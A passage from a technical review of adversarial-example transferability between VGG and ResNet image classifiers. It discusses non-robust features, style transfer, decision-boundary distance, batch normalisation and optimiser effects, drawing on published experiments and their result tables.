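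Nakano became interested in the figure because VGG networks are also unusual in neural style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture in the style of another. The program adjusts an image until its activations inside a trained classifier match the content of one picture and the textures of the other. This works well with VGG networks but usually works badly with other classifiers without extra tricks. Nakano attributed the difference to VGG capturing fewer non-robust features. If a network uses many of these features, the program can match the activations by making changes that mean nothing to a person.

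He tested this by running style transfer with an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an ordinary VGG-19. He searched for good settings for each network and chose the best outputs by eye. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 did far better than the ordinary one. Its pictures looked about as good as VGG-19's at first glance, though they were noisier. The two ResNets differed only in their weights, so the ResNet architecture does not by itself prevent good style transfer.

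The experiment shows that a robust network can do style transfer as VGG does, but it doesn't show that VGG is robust. Nakano was cautious about this, noting that earlier work had found VGG networks only slightly more robust than ResNets. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, was more robust than VGG but had a reputation for poor style transfer.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that AlexNet does work if the program uses its early layers. They also found that the choice of network matters much more for matching textures than for matching content. Since the texture part of the program uses early layers, they measured the robustness of individual layers rather than of whole networks:

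R(f) = average of [maximum over x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂] / average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂

Here f(x) is the output of a layer. The numerator is the furthest that a small perturbation can move this output, and the denominator is the usual distance between the outputs for two different images. If a perturbation can move the output by 2 and the outputs for two images are usually 10 apart, R(f) is 0.2. A lower value means a more robust layer. Dividing by the usual distance makes layers comparable even if one produces much larger numbers than another.

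One experiment compared the robustness of the first four layers of VGG-16, AlexNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The early layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet-50. When style transfer was run with one layer at a time, the early layers of VGG and AlexNet worked and their later, non-robust layers failed, while even the last layer of the robust ResNet gave some results.

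This explains style transfer better than transfer attacks. The predicted label comes from the end of the network, and a perturbation that barely changes the early layers' activations can still grow before it gets there. This evidently happens in VGG, whose later layers are not robust. Engstrom and colleagues also say that the predictions of VGG and AlexNet are not much more robust than those of ResNets.

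Robust early layers might still help more against transferred examples than against white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can choose a perturbation that VGG's later layers will amplify, but an attacker working on another network cannot tune the perturbation to those layers. The measurements of R(f) do not test this, because the numerator uses the worst perturbation for each layer. An experimenter could instead use perturbations made on an Inception network and measure how they grow or shrink through the layers of VGG and ResNet targets.

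Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the role of early layers by retraining parts of VGG-11 and VGG-16 (both with batch normalization), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They divided each network into six modules and trained the whole network on either ordinary or adversarial images. They then reset some of the modules and retrained them on the other kind of image, keeping the rest fixed.

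On CIFAR-10, networks from both families became robust only if their early modules were trained on adversarial images. Retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on unaltered images removed its robustness but hardly changed its accuracy on such images. The ImageNet experiments covered only ResNet-50, and the middle modules also mattered there.

These results give no evidence that VGG's early layers avoid the problem. They are compatible with low values of R(f), because a perturbation can shift a layer's output only slightly but in a harmful direction. The VGG networks may also have differed, since Siddiqui and Breuel used versions with BN and ran their VGG experiments on smaller datasets.

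They also compared the activations that ordinary and adversarial images produce in a ResNet-50 by mapping each activation to a point in two dimensions. After the last block, the two sets of points hardly overlapped. They infer that an adversarial image does not simply imitate an ordinary image of another class. The result may still be consistent with the view of Ilyas and colleagues that the perturbation adds real features of the wrong class. A dog image perturbed to have the fragile features of a cat keeps the visible features of a dog, and its activations could be unusual because natural images rarely combine the two. Such maps can also make groups look more separate than they are.

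### Perturbations made not to transfer

The theory implies that a perturbation without shared features should neither transfer nor teach a new network anything about ordinary images. Nakkiran tested this by constructing perturbations that fool one network and leave similar networks unaffected. He replaced the usual step of targeted PGD with

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α[∇L(f, xₖ, t) + average over i of ∇L(fᵢ, xₖ, y)])

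The first gradient pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps ten other networks fᵢ on the correct class y. All were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18, and separately trained a network on the relabelled images. The table gives his results in percent, with transfer meaning targeted transfer.

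| Attack and limit | Success on the source | Transfer | Accuracy on true labels after training | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, pixel change 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, same limit | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the source network almost every time but almost never transferred to other networks. Networks trained on them learned the visible objects and got nearly all the true labels wrong. Engstrom and colleagues added one of these datasets to their figure, and it fitted the existing trend line.

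This is good evidence that transfer depends on shared features, but we can learn little from it about VGG because the attacked network, the ten others and the new target were all ResNet-18s. The differences in the table therefore come from the perturbations, not the architecture. A point can evidently be low on the trend line for reasons unrelated to what an architecture can learn.

The results also show that attackers can fool a network about 99% of the time through weaknesses that similar networks do not share. A white-box success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how vulnerable a network is to transfer attacks.

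Nakkiran also gives an example of a network that is fragile even though its data contain no non-robust features. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images, each all black or all white except for some random pixel noise, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel value. The ResNet-18 fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one epoch, the network was robust. Two architectures could therefore differ in vulnerability because one fits noisy labels more closely, even if both learn the same useful features.

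### How training affects which features networks share

Ilyas and colleagues regard non-robust features as properties of the data, so different networks trained on the same data should tend to find them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether the training method also matters. Besides training with labels, they used three methods that learn without them: contrastive learning, which gives altered copies of one image similar representations; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of an image; and diffusion models, which remove noise from images.

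They built datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using networks trained with labels. They then trained an encoder on each dataset with each method and fitted a simple linear classifier to its output. Their measure of usefulness was

relative usefulness = accuracy with the chosen features / accuracy with natural images

and they took the lowest value across the four training methods. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the values were 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust features worked well for training with labels and much less well for the other methods, so Li and colleagues describe them as shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

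Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in transfer. Adversarial examples transferred well among a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3 that were all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. They conclude that the training method influences transfer much more than the architecture does.

The comparison of training methods did not include a VGG network, so how one would compare is unknown. The CIFAR-10 networks also differed in more than the training method. For example, the contrastive encoder trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised networks for 50. Still, most transfer studies train VGG networks and ResNets with labels on the same data. If the training method largely determines which non-robust features a network learns, VGG networks and ResNets should share many of them and differ mainly in degree.

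Two networks that rely on the same shortcut will fail on the same perturbation, whether or not that shortcut would help a network trained in another way. Calling the features shortcuts therefore doesn't weaken the explanation of transfer.

Training data can also change how robust a given architecture becomes. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses, then trained a network on them normally. Under an attack with a Euclidean limit of 0.5, it classified 21.85% of the test images correctly, compared with 0% for a network trained on the original images. Engstrom and colleagues argue that ResNets or batch normalization cannot be the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability, since networks with both became more robust when only the training images changed. Li and colleagues measured 18.93% in a similar experiment with a stronger set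 of attacks, so the gain persists, although the network still misclassifies most images. These are white-box results, so they don't show how ResNets and VGG networks compare under transfer attacks.

### When two networks make the same mistake

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) separated cases where the target gives the same wrong label as the source from cases where it gives a different wrong label. They counted only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the source afterwards. On CIFAR-10, they used VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121.

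Most of the examples that transferred got the same wrong label from the target network as from the source. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels per image, so if the target's errors were random, they would match the source's one time in nine. The rate of same mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate, and both rates were higher within an architecture family. This fits the theory well, since a perturbation that contains features of "deer" should make both networks predict "deer".

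But the networks also made different mistakes, even when they had the same architecture and starting weights. Waseda and colleagues suggest that one perturbation can contain non-robust features of two wrong classes, and that each network gives more weight to a different class's features. To test this, they perturbed images to push two networks at once, each towards its own randomly chosen class. The attack worked on more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 images. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, once with the labels chosen for the first network and once with those chosen for the second, and tested them on ordinary images.

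One of the pairs was a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, so the results are the most direct evidence on whether VGG networks can learn the non-robust features of ResNets. The table gives the accuracy of the newly trained networks in percent. STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten classes, with only 5,000 training images.

| Dataset | Networks attacked | Labels come from | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 with BN |
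|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 10.2 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | two ResNet-18s | the first | 50.1 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | two ResNet-18s | the second | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 24.0 | 25.4 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 53.7 | 56.0 |

In the four rows with labels from a ResNet-18, the new VGG-16 did better than the new ResNet-18 in three and was 0.3 points behind in the other. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that VGG networks cannot learn the non-robust features that ResNets use. The result is more striking for the mixed pairs, because the attack had pushed the original VGG-16 towards a different class from the ResNet-18. The features of the ResNet-18's class in the perturbation had therefore not decided the original VGG-16's prediction,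 yet a new VGG-16 learned from them.

The 10.2% needs more caution because it could be the result of one failed training run. On STL-10, a ResNet-18 learned almost as much from VGG-16's labels as another VGG-16 did. Also, if ResNet-18 learned nothing from the features that VGG-16 used, as the 10.2% suggests, examples made on VGG-16 should transfer poorly to ResNets. In *TREND*, they transferred better than examples made on ResNets did to VGG networks.

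The labels may explain the disagreement with the figure from Ilyas and colleagues. In their experiment, the visible objects consistently indicated the wrong class, so a network had to favour non-robust features over visible ones to score well. Waseda and colleagues chose the classes at random, which made the visible objects almost uninformative. A VGG network could do badly in the first setting and well in the second if it can learn non-robust features but relies on them less when the objects are also informative. Ordinary training data contains both kinds of feature, so such a network might still be harder to fool with transfer attacks.

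Other differences could matter too. Waseda and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with batch normalization, and batch normalization may itself make a network rely more on non-robust features. Their perturbations also had to change the predictions of two networks at once, unlike those in an ordinary transfer attack.

Comparing the two labelling rules on the same perturbations would resolve much of this. If VGG fell behind only when the visible objects pointed to the wrong class, the gap would come from which features VGG prefers. If it fell behind under both rules with perturbations made on ResNets, but kept up with those made on an Inception network, the gap would come from VGG learning different features than ResNets do.

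## Accuracy, distance to the decision boundary and batch normalisation

Besides having skip connections, ResNets tend to be more accurate than VGG networks, and they use batch normalisation (BN), which the original VGG networks lack. Higher accuracy or BN could make a network easier to fool even if skip connections do not.

### How the distance to the boundary affects transfer

Take a target with two classes that decides by the sign of a score, w · x + b. The distance from an image x to the decision boundary is

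d = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₂

A perturbation δ carries the image towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ and the shortest route there. The label changes when

‖δ‖₂ cos θ > d

The source model affects δ, and therefore the left side, but d depends only on the target. If d is small, perturbations from any source network succeed at more angles.

The attack results of Ravikumar and colleagues contain rough estimates of d. With κ set to 0, Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the shortest change that gives a wrong label, so the average length of its changes approximates the distance to the boundary. The table gives these lengths and the accuracies for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

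| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.33% | 0.178 | 72.55% | 0.134 |
| VGG-11 with BN | 89.94% | 0.240 | 63.68% | 0.177 |
| VGG-11 | 88.58% | 0.303 | 58.75% | 0.230 |

On both datasets, ResNet-18 has the nearest decision boundary and VGG-11 without BN the farthest. PGD perturbations made on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 average 1.409 in length. If the boundaries were flat, a perturbation of that length would need a cos θ above 0.13 to fool a typical ResNet-18 and above 0.22 to fool a typical VGG-11. A random direction among CIFAR's 3,072 pixel values has a cos θ of around 0.02, so random noise of this length would rarely fool either model, and a transfer attack still needs a direction from the source model that suits the target.

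These distances are the best evidence in *TREND* that its ResNets were weaker targets and not just similar to one another. However, each average covers only images that the network labeled correctly. ResNet-18 labeled more of them correctly, presumably including harder ones close to its boundary, which would lower its average. The distances also measure the shortest path to the boundary, which a transfer attacker cannot compute.

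### The fit between accuracy and distortion

Su and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks tend to need smaller changes. For each network they searched for the smallest pixel budget at which iterated FGSM could force a randomly chosen wrong class. They then fitted a curve to six of their 18 networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet, a network designed by automated search. The result was

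minimum L∞ distortion = [2.9 ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

VGG-16 has an accuracy of 71.5%, so its predicted distortion is

[2.9 × ln(0.285) + 6.2] × 10⁻² ≈ 0.026

ResNet-v2-152 has an accuracy of 77.8%, which gives

[2.9 × ln(0.222) + 6.2] × 10⁻² ≈ 0.018

On the 0–255 scale, these changes are about 6.5 for VGG-16 and 4.7 for the ResNet, so by this formula the ResNet needs a change 28% smaller. Two similar fits give differences of about 38% for the Euclidean length of Carlini and Wagner's changes and 17% for CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary without running an attack.

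The 327 images that all 18 networks labeled correctly are a useful check, because a more accurate network can't look weak on them just because it was tested on harder images. Su and colleagues report the same trend on these images, but their printed formula is steeper, with coefficients of 4.3 and 8.5. It gives 0.031 for VGG-16 and 0.020 for the ResNet. They print the same coefficients for an attack that targets the least likely class, so one of the two formulas may be a copying error.

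The fit is still weak evidence that accuracy makes a network fragile. Its six networks form what Su and colleagues call the Pareto frontier, which means that no other tested network beat any of them on both accuracy and robustness. Robustness has to fall as accuracy rises along such a frontier, so the choice of points determines the slope's direction. Some networks off the frontier are far from fitting the pattern. The small MobileNet mentioned earlier, for example, is easily fooled despite an accuracy of only 59.1%.

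The pattern doesn't hold within the ResNet family either. Accuracy rises from 75.6% for ResNet-v2-50 to 77.8% for ResNet-v2-152, so the formula predicts that distortion falls from 0.021 to 0.018. Su and colleagues instead found that fooling deeper ResNets took slightly larger pixel changes. In transfer tests on ImageNet, examples from outside sources also fooled ResNet-18 more often than the deeper and more accurate ResNet-50.

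The formula also cannot apply to very accurate networks, because it reaches zero at an accuracy of about 88% and would give negative distortions for *TREND*'s CIFAR-10 networks. Even where it works, it describes a targeted white-box attack, and an untargeted transfer attack could rank the networks differently. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, had earlier compared several networks, including ResNets, and reportedly concluded the opposite, that better models are less vulnerable.

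### Accuracy in the TREND networks

In *TREND*, accuracy cannot be separated from architecture family on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, because every ResNet is more accurate than every VGG network on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ResNets score 93.3% to 95.0% and the VGG networks 88.6% to 91.3%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNets score 72.6% to 77.5% and the VGG networks 58.8% to 66.0%. Any effect of accuracy would therefore look like an effect of the ResNet design.

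The transfer metric doesn't remove this problem. It excludes images that either network mislabels before the attack, but a correctly labeled image can still lie close to the boundary. The metric may also add to the problem, because it uses different images for each pair of networks. On CIFAR-100, two ResNets could both label up to about three quarters of the test images correctly, compared with at most 59% for a pair that includes VGG-11. The extra images in the ResNet pair are ones that VGG-11 tends to get wrong. If they are also hard for ResNets, they should be easy to push over the boundary, which would make transfer between ResNets look higher.

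ImageNet allows a better comparison because some of the accuracies nearly match. ResNet-18 scores 69.76% and VGG-11 69.02%, while ResNet-34 scores 73.31% and VGG-19 72.38%. Ravikumar and colleagues write that these four networks have some of the highest column averages. They seem to mean the averages on ImageNet, although the sentence doesn't name a dataset and the figure they refer to also shows CIFAR-10. The sentence follows their remarks on ImageNet, and they explain the high VGG averages by "just two numbers" from transfer within the family, which fits the two VGG networks on the ImageNet list better than the four on the CIFAR lists.

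If the sentence does describe ImageNet, VGG networks with about the same accuracy as ResNets were also among the easiest targets. Transfer within a family raises the ResNet averages too, so it doesn't justify discounting only the VGG results. The advice to avoid ResNets would then apply to VGG networks as well.

The ImageNet result fits the idea that unequal accuracy caused some of the CIFAR gap, since the gap seems to shrink when the accuracies match. But it also counts against a simple version of that idea, in which higher accuracy makes a target easier to fool. The three networks that the sentence leaves out, DenseNet-121, ResNet-101 and the wide ResNet-50, are the most accurate on the list, at 74.43% to 78.47%, so their columns should have had the highest averages if that version were true.

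### How batch normalisation could make a network fragile

For each channel of a layer's output z, BN computes

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

During training, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance over the current batch. At test time, the network instead uses averages of these values stored during training. The network learns γ and β, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

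Dividing by the standard deviation gives weak signals the same scale as strong ones. Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1. With γ = 1, both have a standard deviation of 1 after normalisation. A perturbation that moves the weak channel by only 0.1 then has as much effect on the next layer as one that moves the strong channel by 10. If the weak channel helps to predict the label, the network can easily come to rely on it during training. This is one way BN could make a network use more non-robust features, which are useful but fragile patterns.

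Because μ and σ are fixed after training, one can merge BN into the neighbouring convolution without changing the network's output. As with skip connections, BN must therefore make the network fragile through its effect on the weights learned during training, not through its presence in the finished network.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) give a different reason in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. Normalisation removes information in a batch's mean and variance about how its images differ. This makes it harder for the network to preserve the relative distances between inputs, including the difference between a clear example and an ambiguous one. They illustrate this with points on two concentric circles. In a deep linear network with BN and untrained weights, the two classes had mixed by the 14th layer, but they stayed apart in a network without BN.

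Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) proposed the account based on non-robust features in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. They tested it with datasets like those of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial perturbations supply the useful information. When they trained a ResNet-18 on images with randomly chosen target labels, the version with BN began to learn after about 25 epochs, while the version without BN stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing.

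In another dataset, the robust features of each image indicated one class and the non-robust features another. Benz and colleagues found that a network with BN first learned the robust features, its agreement with them peaking at around 80%, and later followed the non-robust ones more often. Without BN, the network followed the robust features throughout.

This suggests why VGG networks without BN, but not those with it, might learn fewer non-robust features. It fits the finding of Waseda and colleagues that a VGG-16 with BN learned a ResNet's non-robust features well. But a network that fails to learn may just have needed a different learning rate. BN makes training less sensitive to settings like this, so using the same settings for both versions could have favoured the network with BN.

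Another explanation is that BN's stored statistics do not match adversarial images, which produce different means and variances from ordinary images. *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes a loss of accuracy to this mismatch and proposes that the target take its statistics from a second, pretrained network that processes the same image. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) also links the weakness to how BN estimates its statistics. On this view, a network with BN could be fragile even if it had learned the same features as one without.

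### White-box experiments with and without BN

Galloway and colleagues trained an eight-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 with and without BN. BN raised its accuracy on ordinary images from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered its accuracy under a PGD attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 92.6% to 94.5% and accuracy under attack fell from 27.1% to 10%.

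Higher accuracy is unlikely to explain such losses. In one comparison on MNIST, a small fully connected network scored 97.95% without BN and 97.88% with it. Under an iterated attack with ε = 0.1, it scored 66.7% without BN and 22.9% with it. On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer VGG network with BN and an 11-layer one without it both scored about 90.4% on ordinary images, but 40.6% and 53.7% respectively under attack. Depth also matters, as a 13-layer network without BN scored 40.3% under attack, slightly less than the 43.8% of an 11-layer network with BN.

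Benz and colleagues report even clearer cases, in which some forms of normalisation lowered both accuracy and robustness. Layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image instead of across the batch, reduced a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 92.15% to 90.37%. Its accuracy under a PGD attack with a Euclidean limit of 0.25 fell from 29.24% to 7.24%. If accuracy alone explained robustness, the less accurate network would have been more robust.

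The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the attack. Under a single FGSM step of 4/255, Benz and colleagues found that BN raised VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.26% to 51.28%. They explain the reversal by measuring how much the gradient changes near an image:

average of cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + ν))

Here ν is a small amount of random noise. When the measure is near 1, the gradient keeps its direction, so a single step along it works well. BN lowers the measure, which makes a single step less reliable, whereas PGD can correct its direction between steps. By the same measure, removing skip connections from a ResNet-20 made almost no difference, while removing them from a ResNet-56 made a difference early in training but hardly any at the end.

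*Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also found VGG networks more vulnerable with BN, but by much less. The success rate was 3.93 percentage points higher for FGSM, 0.63 for PGD and 1.80 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The difference for PGD might be small because the attack succeeded on nearly all the images with both versions. The FGSM result is the opposite of what Benz and colleagues found, so the effect of BN on one-step attacks is not consistent.

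BN's effect on robustness also changes under adversarial training. Benz and colleagues found that BN had no influence on robustness when they trained only on adversarial images. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022), which focuses on training with a mixture of clean and adversarial images, reports large gains from leaving BN out. The two results are compatible if a single set of BN statistics cannot represent both kinds of image well.

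In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) took an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and continued training only its BN layers, using adversarial images. The network gained some robustness, but when they trained only the BN layers of a network with random weights, it gained no meaningful robustness. The harm from BN thus depends partly on the values its layers have learned, and retraining those layers can undo some of that harm.

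### Comparing the families when neither has BN

If BN fully explained ResNets' weakness, removing it should make the two families equally robust. Benz and colleagues tested a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 with and without BN. Without it, the two networks have almost the same accuracy on ordinary images in each dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary images and under two PGD attacks.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary images | Euclidean limit 0.25 | Pixel limit 1/255 |
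|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 91.89 | 34.01 | 63.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 92.15 | 29.24 | 49.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 with BN | 93.70 | 28.61 | 56.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 with BN | 95.60 | 9.15 | 36.37 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 71.59 | 15.55 | 1.79 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 71.60 | 28.00 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 with BN | 73.37 | 6.04 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 with BN | 76.54 | 19.50 | 0.53 |

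On CIFAR-10, the ResNet without BN is still less robust than the matching VGG network, by 13.9 points under the pixel limit. Neither BN nor a difference in accuracy can explain this gap. On ImageNet, the ResNet without BN is more robust than the VGG network. ResNets are therefore weaker on CIFAR but not on ImageNet in both the white-box and transfer results.

Differences in training might account for part of this. On CIFAR-10, Benz and colleagues trained the ResNet-50s for 350 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1, and the VGG networks for 300 epochs with a rate of 0.01. For ImageNet, they trained the ResNets themselves but took the VGG networks from the torchvision library.

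Galloway and colleagues attacked several torchvision networks, including ResNet-18 and VGG-11. *TREND* may have used the same weights on ImageNet, since its VGG-19 accuracy of 72.38% matches the torchvision figure that Benz and colleagues give. The next table shows top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the network's five best guesses. The attack changed each pixel value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale.

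| Network | Ordinary images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 88.63% | 37.12% |
| VGG-11 with BN | 89.81% | 26.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.65% | 31.07% |
| VGG-19 | 90.88% | 34.19% |
| VGG-19 with BN | 91.84% | 24.49% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.97% | 34.75% |

ResNet-18 is less robust than the equally accurate VGG-11 without BN, but more robust than VGG-11 with BN. DenseNet-121, which also has BN and skip connections, is about ten points more robust than a VGG-19 with BN that has nearly the same ordinary accuracy. So on ImageNet, which family is weaker can depend on which version of VGG the experimenter chose.

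On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues also tested wide ResNets, including one that needed only a single BN layer because it used a special initialisation. Its accuracy under PGD was 20.3%, compared with 14.9% for the standard version, but both were far below the eight-layer VGG networks. The wide ResNets were also deeper, wider and more accurate than the VGG networks, so this comparison cannot isolate the role of skip connections. Galloway and colleagues recommend that future work do this.

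### BN in the source and in the target

Besides their white-box tests, Galloway and colleagues ran a transfer test that varied whether the target network used BN. They used two VGG-11 networks, one with BN and one without, to make adversarial examples from 2,048 ImageNet images, then measured the top-1 accuracy of deeper VGG networks on those examples. Lower accuracy means the target is easier to attack.

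| Target | Source: VGG-11 without BN | Source: VGG-11 with BN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 37.8% | 58.2% |
| VGG-13 with BN | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| VGG-16 | 43.8% | 61.6% |
| VGG-16 with BN | 49.6% | 54.1% |
| VGG-19 | 47.9% | 64.4% |
| VGG-19 with BN | 53.8% | 58.7% |

Targets with BN were 5.7 to 13.2 points easier to fool than targets without it when the source had BN, and 5.1 to 5.9 points harder to fool when the source had no BN. Examples evidently transfer better when both networks have BN or both lack it.

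The additive model from earlier can separate this bonus from the weakness of the target. Let Δb be the extra weakness of a target with BN, and c the bonus for matching the source. If the bonus is the same for both kinds of network, the measured gap between targets with and without BN is Δb + c for a source with BN and Δb − c for a source without it. The average of the two gaps is Δb, and half their difference is c.

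Δb is 4.1 points for VGG-13, 0.9 for VGG-16 and −0.1 for VGG-19, while c is 9.2, 6.7 and 5.8 respectively. On average, a target with BN is only 1.6 points weaker, while the effect of matching the source is 7.2 points. The targets with BN also start from a higher accuracy, by nearly two points for VGG-16 and VGG-19. Measuring the drop from that starting point raises the average weakness to roughly 3 points, which is still much smaller than one might expect from the white-box results.

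The matching bonus would affect *TREND*'s column averages, because all its ResNets have BN and only half of its CIFAR VGG networks do. If we leave out transfer between copies of the same architecture, each ResNet and each VGG network with BN shares BN with five of the seven other architectures. A VGG network without BN matches only one other, so the VGG networks average three matches out of seven. A bonus of 7.2 points would therefore make the ResNet columns look about 2 points weaker relative to the VGG columns, although the bonus on CIFAR could be larger or smaller than on ImageNet.

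BN also affects how well adversarial examples made on a network transfer to others. Benz and colleagues removed BN from the source network and left the targets unchanged. Using iterated FGSM, they obtained the following transfer rates between the two families.

| Dataset | Source → target | Source with BN | Source without BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 → VGG-16 | 73.3% | 99.6% |
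| ImageNet | VGG-19 → ResNet-50 | 47.3% | 65.4% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 71.6% | 87.0% |

Removing batch normalisation (BN) from the source network raises all four rates. Benz and colleagues attribute this to robust features, which a network without BN uses more and which they think transfer better. The rates rose even though the targets probably had BN, in which case the source and targets would no longer have matched in that respect.

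VGG networks without BN may therefore have looked like strong sources in *TREND*, which would make ResNets look more susceptible. With BN in both sources, the CIFAR-10 rates above differ by 12.4 points between the two directions. If only the VGG source lacks BN, the difference grows to 26.3 points with the same targets. On ImageNet, attacks transfer better in the opposite direction, from ResNet to VGG, whether or not the sources have BN. A VGG source without BN can thus exaggerate the difference on CIFAR, but BN doesn't explain why the direction changes on ImageNet.

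### BN and the VGG-11 pair in TREND

The PGD transfer rates between copies of one architecture in *TREND*, given earlier, seem to show how much BN matters. With SGD on CIFAR-10, adding BN to VGG-11 closes

(83.04 − 58.57) / (89.89 − 58.57) ≈ 78%

of the gap to ResNet-18. The same calculation for the other dataset and for Adam, a different training optimiser, gives much lower values. The last column of the table also counts the images on which PGD failed but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded.

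| Dataset | Optimiser | Share of the gap that BN closes | Share with PGD's failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SGD | 78% | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam | −6% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | SGD | 23% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adam | 17% | 41% |

With Adam on CIFAR-10, the transfer rate is slightly lower with BN (49.08%) than without it (51.84%), so the gap widens. But PGD fooled the VGG-11 without BN on an average of only 3,288 images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled it on 8,277. With BN, PGD fooled the source on 8,287 images, almost as many as Carlini and Wagner's attack did. Much of BN's effect here was to make PGD work better on the source.

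These percentages don't measure how vulnerable VGG-11 is to examples made on a different architecture, because adding BN changes the source network as well as the target. Examples made on one copy with BN could fool another more often because the two copies learn more similar features, even if neither is easier to fool with examples made on an Inception network. BN also raised VGG-11's accuracy in three of the four cases, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of BN from that of accuracy.

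Benz and colleagues found that sources transfer better without BN, yet in *TREND* the copies without BN transferred worse, which makes the CIFAR-10 figure harder to interpret. The targets without BN may have been much harder to fool, the copies may have been less alike, or PGD's difficulties may have made this VGG-11 a poor source. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could attack both versions of VGG-11 with the same adversarial examples, crafted on models from another family, some with BN and some without.

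## How much training changes, and what a defender gains by choosing an architecture

Training differences could explain many of the gaps between ResNets and VGG networks. One way to judge how much they matter is to train the same architecture in different ways and measure how much the transfer rates change.

### Optimisers and learning rates

Ravikumar and colleagues trained the same architectures with SGD and with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On CIFAR-10, PGD transfer between ResNet-18s with different random seeds rose from 89.89% with SGD to 98.19% with Adam, while transfer between copies of VGG-11 with BN fell from 83.04% to 49.08%. The difference between the two architectures grew from 7 percentage points to 49 on CIFAR-10, and from 17 to 29 on CIFAR-100.

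Changing the optimiser here changes both the source and target models, and tests across optimisers help to separate the two effects. The table gives the CIFAR-10 transfer rates in percent.

| Source → target | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 with BN |
|---|---|---|
| SGD → SGD | 89.89 | 83.04 |
| SGD → Adam | 91.63 | 62.09 |
| Adam → SGD | 95.34 | 50.42 |
| Adam → Adam | 98.19 | 49.08 |

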